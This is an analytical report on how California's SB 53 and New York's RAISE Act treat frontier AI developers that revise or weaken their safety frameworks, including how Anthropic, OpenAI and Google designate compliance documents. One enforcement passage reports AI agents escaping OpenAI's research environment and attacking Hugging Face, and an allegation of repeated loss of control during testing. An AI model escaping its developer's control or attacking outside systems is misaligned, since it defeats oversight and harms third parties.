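# Changing a Frontier AI Safety Framework: Revision Rights and Liability under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

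## What do the two laws require, and who enforces them?

California and New York each have a law requiring the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also known as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable current models. Each company writes its own plan and may revise it, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Neither statute expressly addresses a company that openly revises its plan to lower its own standards. Depending on how the duty to comply interacts with the freedom to revise, the company may still be liable for breaking its earlier commitments, or the revision may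 have replaced them.

Both statutes call the plan a "frontier AI framework", meaning documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Much of a typical framework consists of conditional promises. For instance, a company might promise to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, to decide in advance which test result counts as dangerous, and to withhold any model that reaches it until certain safeguards are ready. Developers wrote such documents, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before any statute required them.

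In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted law, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore made frameworks compulsory and left most of their content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers alongside California's and New York's.

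### Which companies and which risks

Both laws use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds to determine which developers they cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory controlled by a high-revenue parent company counts as large. Only large frontier developers must have a framework.

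"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
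- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Both definitions exclude information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. A framework therefore does not have to cover discrimination, defamation or most harms to individual users, however serious, and a company can relax its policy on them without changing anything these two laws require it to have.

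### California's duties and penalties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the National Law Review notes that it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code. Under that section, a large frontier developer must write a framework, "implement" it, "comply with" it, and publish it "clearly and conspicuously". The duty to follow the framework is stated only in the words "comply with", and no later clause defines compliance.

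The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. The core technical topics are the capability thresholds that mark a model as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Others are standards and best practices, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The remaining topic is how the developer revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year. The legislators thus expected frameworks to change, and a developer that never revisited its framework could fail to comply with the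 statute for that reason alone.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third parties and the other steps it took under the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't limit redactions to the first version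 of a framework, so a developer can also redact parts of a revised one.

The act also has a misstatement rule, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, their management of it, or their compliance with the framework. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

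Section 22757.15 sets out four grounds on which a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty:

1. It fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires.
2. It makes a statement that the misstatement rule forbids.
3. It fails to report an incident as required.
4. It fails to comply with its own framework.

The last ground does not require harm. A developer that skips a promised test has failed to comply even if the model turns out to be harmless. This ground is also separate from failure to publish, which suggests that the act covers more than publication.

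The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million for each one. That maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The act contains no method for counting violations, so a company that ignores one commitment across three model releases may have committed one violation or three. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

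Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, though customers, competitors and advocacy groups can complain to that office. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the act. Outsiders rarely see whether a company ran a promised test, so these employees may be the most likely source of evidence that it did not.

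Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's successive versions, including one that required a safety protocol to describe testing procedures "in specific detail". That version would also have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols, with a summary going to the Attorney General. Legislators removed both provisions before enactment. A California Assembly committee analysis records other late changes. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the misstatement rule gained an exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Removing the audit most weakens the adherence duty, because no outsider routinely compares what a company did with what its framework required. Checking compliance therefore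 depends largely on company summaries, staff reports and the Attorney General's own investigations.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a further bill to amend it, according to Wiley's law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That bill, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, became law on 27 March 2026. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the whole article added by the December law and replaced it with a new one, much of it word for word from SB 53. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the new article, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

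The clauses on revision are the same as California's in all but numbering. So is the misstatement rule, with its good-faith exception. The four grounds for a penalty also match. The main points of comparison are these:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten |
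| Revision | Yearly review; new text and justification within 30 days of a material modification | Same |
| Misstatement rule | Materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
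| Who may sue for it | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private right of action |
| General power to make rules | None in the act | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

The RAISE Act's words "in detail" have no counterpart in SB 53, and they resemble the phrase that California's legislators removed. A developer that weakened its framework by replacing a precise threshold with a general assurance would therefore have more trouble defending the new text in New York, although how much detail is enough is still unsettled.

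New York also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt regulations to implement the act. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It might also use its rulemaking power to define "material modification," which neither legislature defined. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable authority. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own, and the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature, but neither can add to the duties concerning frameworks.

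Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the reported information materially changes. The act lists only corporate information (names, addresses, owners and contacts), so a change to a safety commitment does not by itself require a new filing unless the office adds frameworks to the form. After a hearing, the office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that false information in the statement goes uncorrected. The good-faith exception to the misstatement rule does not apply to this penalty.

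In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule for sending its internal-use summaries with another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing. In New York, it must request the new schedule and the office must agree. New York's legislators therefore knew how to make a developer's choice depend on official consent, but they did not require consent for a new framework.

The two legislatures stated their purpose in nearly the same sentence. California declared its intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. New York's version has "and" instead of "but", which can make little difference. The sentence shows that both legislatures were concerned with careful conduct as well as published documents. California's act also includes an instruction, absent from New York's, to construe it liberally to effectuate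 its purposes. A court choosing between two readings of "comply with" would therefore have more reason in California to prefer the one that gives the words practical effect.

### Enforcement so far

New York's act is not yet in force, so it has not been enforced. As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued for a penalty under section 22757.15. The closest case is a lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on a different legal basis.

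In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not regard the incident as meeting SB 53's threshold for a report. That is consistent with the statutory definition, under which unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the last covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI,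 which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it. The threshold governs only incident reports, so the absence of a reportable incident does not settle whether OpenAI had complied with its framework.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Two allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* closely resemble SB 53's grounds. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*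 (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

The complaint's caption, however, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute. Remedies may explain the choice, since Section 22757.15 provides for a civil penalty and does not mention an injunction, while this suit seeks a court order for OpenAI to stop. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act preserve duties and remedies under other law, so complying with either would not bar such a suit.

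More enforcement may follow, as Bonta told Reuters that his office is building an AI accountability programme (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). But a federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged that the California and New York acts could be prime targets (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). There is no decided case on the adherence duty, so for now its meaning has to come from the wording of the statutes and from older law.

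### The disclosure-only reading

Under one interpretation of that wording, the disclosure-only reading, developers may revise their frameworks freely, so the adherence duty requires only that they disclose changes on time. This would leave the duty with very little force. A company would be liable for breaking a commitment that was still in its framework, but not if it first removed the commitment and published the change on time, however dangerous the removal. The argument has five premises.

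1. *The developer writes the standard.* The statutes list the topics that a framework must address. The company supplies the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards.

2. *The developer may change the standard without approval.* A material modification calls for publication and a justification. Neither act makes its validity depend on the consent of a regulator, and neither sets a test that the justification must pass.

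3. *Conduct is judged by the version in force.* A developer must comply with "its own" framework, which on this view means the text that applies when it acts. This is an inference, since neither act has a clause on superseded versions.

4. *A disclosed change is not a false statement.* A company that announces that it has dropped a safeguard has told the truth about its risk management, so the misstatement rule gives the Attorney General no second route to a penalty.

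5. *No minimum content stops the weakening.* A framework must cover every topic on the list, but no clause fixes how demanding it must be on any of them, so a developer could revise again and again and never reach a floor.

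## What must a developer do when it changes its framework?

The disclosure-only reading depends on revision being easy, and both laws make it easy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has three short provisions on the subject, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same three. Together they require a large frontier developer to do the following:

1. *Describe how it updates the framework.* The framework must cover "revisiting and updating" itself, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" leaves a developer free to have no such criteria. New York's requirement of detail applies here too.
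2. *Review the framework at least once a year.* The developer must then update it "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises this as a duty to update every year, which overstates it, because a developer may finish its review and change nothing. It doesn't have to publish the result of the review either.
3. *Publish a material modification.* The developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

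Neither act specifies when the 30 days begin, but the natural starting point is the day the developer adopts the change. On that reading, a company that adopts a new text on 1 March has until 31 March to publish it. The publication deadline does not settle which version governs the company's conduct in between.

Neither act requires a developer to get approval for a change, give advance notice or wait before the change takes effect. The developer also doesn't have to mark what has changed, keep the old version online or send the new one to a state agency.

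The legislature chose to let developers publish a revised framework after the change takes effect, since the same section of SB 53 requires transparency reports before or at the same time as a model's release. A company could thus lower a safety standard on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday, and publish the revised framework four weeks later. Tuesday's transparency report would have to summarise the steps the company took under its framework, but it would not have to mention that the framework had just changed.

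Missing the deadline is itself a violation. In a July 2025 analysis available through CalMatters, an Assembly committee proposed giving developers 30 days to correct a first minor violation without penalty. Under that proposal, a developer could have corrected a missed deadline by publishing the document. Trade groups later asked for at least 60 days. The enacted law has no such grace period, so a developer that publishes on day 31 must rely on the Attorney General to show restraint or on a court to set a low penalty.

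### What counts as a material modification?

Neither act defines "material modification", and neither does the early guidance from law firms. Mayer Brown (2025) repeats the phrase without explaining it, and Davis Wright Tremaine puts it in quotation marks. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report, but not how it decides which framework changes are material.

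A court could apply at least three tests:

- *Effect on risk.* A change is material if it makes a catastrophe noticeably more or less likely.
- *Effect on a commitment's content.* A change is material if it alters what the developer has promised to do, when it must do it, or which models the promise covers.
- *Importance to a reader.* A change is material if the government or the public would consider it important in judging how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

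Suppose a framework defines "deployment" as making a model available to third parties. Before each deployment, the company tests how much the model helps novices with a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, and an outside laboratory repeats the test. If the model raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points or more, the company "will" withhold it until certain safeguards are ready. The company then makes four edits, which the three tests would classify as follows:

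| Edit | Effect on risk | Effect on content | Importance to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Making a model available to third parties" becomes "giving third parties access to a model" | Not material | Not material | Not material |
| The threshold rises from 10 to 20 points | Probably material | Material | Material |
| The outside laboratory's test disappears | Disputable | Material | Material |
| "Will withhold" becomes "aims to withhold" | Disputable | Material | Material |

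The reworded definition is harmless only because it still covers the same cases. If the new wording were "giving the general public access to a model", a release to selected business customers would no longer count as deployment, and every commitment tied to deployment would stop applying to it. That edit would look minor but would be material under any of the tests.

The raised threshold shows a weakness in the risk test. The company could argue that its current models score only 5 points, so the change makes no practical difference yet, or that new trials showed the old threshold to be too cautious. These are reasons for the change and belong in a published justification, where outsiders can examine them. But if the company could use them to show that the change is immaterial, it would never have to publish them.

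Nobody can say with confidence how much deleting the outside test would raise the chance of a catastrophe, and the company may believe that its own test would catch the same dangers. A reader would still want to know about the deletion, because without the outside test few outsiders can check what the company reports.

The change from "will" to "aims to" affects the adherence duty, though it may not affect risk as long as the company keeps withholding dangerous models. A company that releases a model it had promised to withhold has broken its framework, but one that only aimed to withhold the model can reply that it tried. The July version of SB 53 partly guarded against such wording by requiring the yearly auditor to report any part of a protocol that was too unclear for anyone to determine compliance. Legislators removed that requirement along with the rest of the audit.

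The content test works well for these edits, but it is both too broad and too narrow. Moving the annual review from March to April would count as material, but deleting a passage in which the company admits that its tests are unreliable would not, because that passage contains no promise.

The most convincing test of whether a change is material is whether it would be important to a reader. The misstatement rule also uses the word "materially", which in law usually means important to the people who rely on a statement. The legislature also found that mandatory reporting was needed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". Since the government is part of the intended audience, the test should assume a reader who understands such documents and would notice that "aims to" weakens a promise.

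The reader test could still miss a gradual change. A company that raised its threshold by one point in each of ten revisions might call each change too small to be material. Neither act has a rule for adding the changes together, though a court could compare the last version with the first. A cautious developer would avoid the problem by treating any change to a safety commitment as material, since writing a justification is a small burden compared with a penalty.

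### Must a developer publish immaterial edits?

A developer probably has to publish even minor edits to its framework. The 30-day rule covers only material modifications, but both acts also impose a standing duty to publish the framework that applies to the developer's models. If the company has adopted a new text and its website still shows the old one, the published document is no longer quite the framework in use.

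The two duties are best read to mean that a developer must publish every edit it adopts within a reasonable time, but must add a justification only if the edit is material. Read literally, they give the developer 30 days to publish a material change but set no period for a minor one, so the minor change might be due at once. A court is unlikely to accept that result. The penalty for failing to post a corrected typo on the website should be negligible, because penalties depend on severity.

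A more serious problem arises when a company wrongly classifies a change as immaterial and replaces the text on its website without comment. The new version is public, but without a published justification, readers can discover the change only by comparing the new version with a copy of the old one that someone else saved. SB 53 requires a developer to keep redacted information for five years, but it has no general requirement to keep superseded frameworks.

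### Is the developer bound by its own amendment procedure?

A revision does not need the state's approval, but a company may have promised to get someone else's. Suppose its framework allows only the board of directors to raise a capability threshold, and the chief executive raises one without asking the board. The company still publishes the new text and a justification on time.

A developer that publishes a change on time but skips the board approval its framework requires has probably still broken the law. Updating is one of the topics a framework must cover, so the approval rule is part of the framework and the developer must follow it. The statutory definition supports this reading because a framework includes organisational protocols, and a rule about who may approve changes is one. Publishing on time satisfies the publication duty but does not excuse the breach of the approval rule.

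The company's best defence is that the act only requires it to describe how it updates the framework, and that a description of usual practice is not a promise. This defence would be weaker if the framework sets a rule, such as "The board must approve any change to a threshold", than if it leaves room for exceptions, such as "we generally consult the board about significant changes". A developer that commits to revising its safeguards whenever a model passes a certain test can also break its framework by failing to revise them.

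Neither act specifies whether a change takes effect if a company makes it without the board approval its framework promised. If it does, the company has committed one violation, by skipping the vote. If it doesn't, the old threshold still applies, and each model released under the new one may be a further violation. A company could also try to remove the board's role first and then raise the threshold. Whether the board must approve that first change depends on how broadly the company wrote the original approval rule.

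A company that reserves the right to amend its framework at any time, by any means, avoids these difficulties. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to promise as little as possible about amendments. New York limits this somewhat by requiring developers to describe in detail how they handle updates, since merely reserving the right to amend hardly does that.

### What must the justification contain?

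The statutes require "a justification for that modification" but do not specify what it must contain. A bare announcement, such as "We have updated our framework to reflect our current approach," is probably insufficient because it gives no reason for the change. The words "for that modification" suggest that each material change needs its own reason, so one general statement covering many unrelated changes would be risky.

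A single sentence explaining the change could be enough if it gave a reason, such as "We raised the threshold from 10 to 20 points because new trials showed that a 10-point gain did not help novices complete the whole process." The company would not have to attach the trials, estimate the effect on risk or discuss alternatives. Legislators had considered requiring this kind of detail in transparency reports. The July version of the bill required those reports to give the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, the process that led to the decision and the limitations of the underlying assessments, but the enacted law does not include these requirements.

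It is less clear whether the reason must be a *good* one, but a court would more likely accept any genuine reason that relates to the change. The act gives courts no standard for rejecting a justification, whereas its redaction clause lists the acceptable grounds and permits only redactions that are "necessary" to serve them. A court could still reject a justification that did not support the change, because to justify something can mean to show that it is right, and the legislature could have used the weaker word "explanation".

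A company could then write, "Our competitors release models without this test, and we cannot accept the delay." This reason would satisfy the revision clause, though it would alarm many readers. If the real reason were different, the misstatement rule might apply. An honest but poor reason could draw criticism from customers, staff and legislators, but not a penalty under this clause.

Omitting the justification is a violation. The penalty clause covers failure to publish "a compliant document", so it should also cover publishing a justification that gives no reason. New York's office could specify by regulation what a justification must contain.

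### How much can a developer redact?

A developer may redact any document it publishes to comply with the section, which appears to include the justification as well as the framework. Redaction was part of SB 53's design from an early stage. According to a California State Senate press release, companies would disclose their safety protocols in redacted form to protect intellectual property.

A company might redact its 10-point threshold on the ground that the figure would help someone trying to misuse the model. If it later raised the threshold to 20 points and redacted that figure too, the old and new versions would look identical to the public. The company would still have to publish a justification and describe the redaction, but if it published nothing, no outsider could tell from the documents that the threshold had changed.

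The redaction must be necessary for one of the purposes listed in the act, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. A company could perhaps hide the figure, but it would struggle to defend hiding the fact that the threshold had risen, because that fact alone would be of little use to an attacker or competitor. Under the five-year retention rule, the full text should still exist if the Attorney General investigates.

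### Why did the drafters choose disclosure over approval?

The revision clause comes from a stricter bill, California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a materially modified safety protocol within 30 days and send a copy to the Attorney General. They would also have had to describe the amendment procedure in detail, keep dated records of every revision and give the Attorney General the unredacted text on request. The bill did not require developers to get approval for a change or justify it.

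It needed them less because it limited what a revision could do. Every protocol had to contain protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that revised its protocol below that standard would have broken the law whatever it published. SB 53 kept the 30-day deadline and added the justification, but dropped the requirement that a protocol meet a standard of reasonable care.

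In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical" in regulating a technology still in its infancy, and asked for rules that could keep pace with it. The working group he then appointed favoured having companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, arguing that departures from good practice would then become visible and attract scrutiny. The same reasoning applies when a developer weakens its framework, but it depends on verification, and the legislature later removed the audit that would have provided it.

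Supporters presented the lack of prescribed standards as a strength. In a letter reproduced in the Senate's floor analysis, the bill's sponsors wrote that it "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using". In its letter of support, included in the Assembly committee's September analysis, Anthropic welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the previous bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" (both analyses are available through CalMatters). Anthropic also warned that competition could tempt laboratories to "dial back" their safety programmes, and argued that SB 53 would let them compete while remaining transparent. A power to approve revisions would have fitted badly with this approach, because an official cannot judge a proposed threshold without a standard to judge it against.

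These reasons explain why a developer may revise its framework without permission, but they do not show that legislators saw compliance as only a matter of disclosure. In the same letter, Anthropic described companies as accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and subject to monetary penalties if they break them.

The July 2025 text already contained the revision clause and its justification requirement, at a time when developers had to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. The September amendments added the words "comply with", the yearly review and the duty to describe how the framework is updated. The revision clause was therefore not written as an exception to an express duty to comply. A developer can fairly answer that "implement" already meant something similar, and that legislators left the revision clause unchanged when they strengthened the duty.

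New York copied California's revision clause when it amended the RAISE Act, a change Governor Kathy Hochul had made a condition of signing the original act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's drafting history is therefore also relevant to New York's clause.

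## Which of a developer's documents is it legally bound to follow?

The rules on revision apply only to the document that serves as a developer's framework under the statutes. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies, but each has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations and kept the older document as a voluntary policy. A company can therefore make a detailed public safety commitment that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to keep.

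### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that this document "will serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", while the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sets out a tiered system for evaluating what models can do in these areas and explains how the company approaches mitigations, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

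Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months later. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keep at least its existing protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a third party will check annually whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. SB 53 makes the voluntary policy's commitments enforceable only as far as the compliance framework repeats them, and Anthropic's announcement of that framework mentions no comparable reporting schedule or outside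 review.

The voluntary policy is stricter in some respects, but it omits some risks that the compliance framework covers. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub still listed all three as risks covered by the compliance framework.

The July list also includes harmful manipulation, which the December announcement did not mention. Anthropic may have added the category in between, or the announcement may have left it out. If Anthropic added it, the change was not clearly a material modification, because manipulation is not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. The announcement also does not describe how Anthropic will revise the framework, which SB 53 requires the framework itself to cover.

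### OpenAI before and after May 2026

OpenAI made the same split on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that for the purposes of California's act "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". The document also serves as a public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

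SB 53 required a published framework from 1 January, but OpenAI does not appear to have publicly designated one before May. The Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate for that period. The best evidence is a February dispute that Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said that the group had misread it and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. In Nolan's account, OpenAI did not argue that the framework fell outside the law. In its safety report for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI also described the release as activating safeguards under the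 framework.

This evidence is not conclusive, because a company can answer an accusation on its merits without conceding that the law applies. But if OpenAI had denied that the Preparedness Framework was its statutory framework, it would have had to point to another published document or admit that it had none, and having none would have been a violation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fit the statute poorly, which may be one reason OpenAI replaced it. Its definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the statutory threshold for a catastrophic risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, are close to the statute's.

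If the Preparedness Framework did bind OpenAI until May, its replacement made any commitment that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework voluntary, even though that document's text did not change. This should count as a material modification because it changed which commitments are legally enforceable. OpenAI published the new framework, but its announcement gives no reason for removing the other commitments from the statute's scope. A general wish to explain how its practices align with the law is probably not a justification for that change.

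Since 28 May, OpenAI has been able to delete a safeguard found only in the Preparedness Framework without having a statutory duty to explain the change. OpenAI could reply that it modified nothing, since it still uses both documents and they "together describe OpenAI's practices". That reply is accurate about practice but does not address enforcement.

### How specific is OpenAI's compliance framework?

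OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three capability tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. These definitions are fairly detailed, but OpenAI does not attach particular safeguards to each tier. It promises to apply "appropriate" mitigations and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company uses its "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it "may" consult outside experts.

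The Preparedness Framework is more specific on at least one point. Nolan reports that it requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether those safeguards were necessary for every such model or only for one that could also work independently over long periods. They could have this dispute because the document tied the safeguards to a risk threshold, so an outsider could look for them and report that they seemed to be missing. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the same critic would have to show that OpenAI's mitigations were not "appropriate", which is much harder.

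Some promises in the newer document are still easy to check. OpenAI promises to evaluate each covered model before deployment and to explain in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Attorney General could ask for that explanation, and if OpenAI had never written it, the breach would be clear.

The update clause is one of the more precise parts. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and the company must present material ones to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It must also publish "changes and justifications for material updates" in a changelog within 30 days of the update. The 30 days run from the update itself, which settles a point the statutes leave open. The changelog also goes further than the statutes, which do not require a developer to mark what it has changed.

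The clause gives the committee "oversight" but does not require its approval. OpenAI would therefore break its own procedure if it never showed the committee a material revision, but probably not if it went ahead over the committee's objections. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework every year, and to write a corrective plan if an assessment finds that it has not followed the framework. That second promise applies only under the EU code.

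### What have other developers designated?

Google appears to have kept a single document. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher tentatively welcomed this and considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of separate documents unnecessary. If Google has no other framework, the law requires it to follow its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, and every material change to that document falls under the 30-day rule.

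In its update clause, Google promises to review at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is adhering to it. The clause does not mention the 30-day deadline or a justification. The changelog for the April version lists new capability thresholds and a higher security standard, but seldom gives reasons for the changes. The GovAI researcher observed that this was also the first version Google released without a press release. If the document is Google's statutory framework, the company needed to publish its reasons somewhere, even though the main changes strengthened the framework.

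A developer's commitments may not be firm even if it keeps only one document. The security levels in Google's framework are recommendations, and the framework allows Google to judge its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. A company that expects the state to enforce every sentence of its safety policy has a reason to include such alternatives.

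Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also published safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Meta's and Microsoft's, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, includes xAI's. Neither source shows which document each company treats as its framework under SB 53.

| Developer | General safety policy | Framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
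| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework since 28 May 2026; probably the Preparedness Framework before then |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Probably the same document |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (unrelated to OpenAI's) | Unclear |
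| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Unclear |

California does not collect developers' frameworks, so there is no official list of them. New York's office could create one by requiring developers to file theirs.

### What happens when a developer weakens a voluntary policy?

Suppose a company promises in its voluntary policy that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. In its compliance framework, it promises only to evaluate models, without specifying who will do so. The company then deletes the promise of outside testing, tests its next model in-house, and releases it.

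The company has not changed its compliance framework, so it has no modification to publish or justify within 30 days. It has also done what the framework requires by evaluating the model. The Attorney General would have no claim under the adherence duty, even if the outside test was the company's most valuable safeguard.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain the change unless its compliance framework contained the same commitment. Anthropic did publish its reasons, and it promises to log every revision on its website and in the policy. That promise is also voluntary, so the company could withdraw it.

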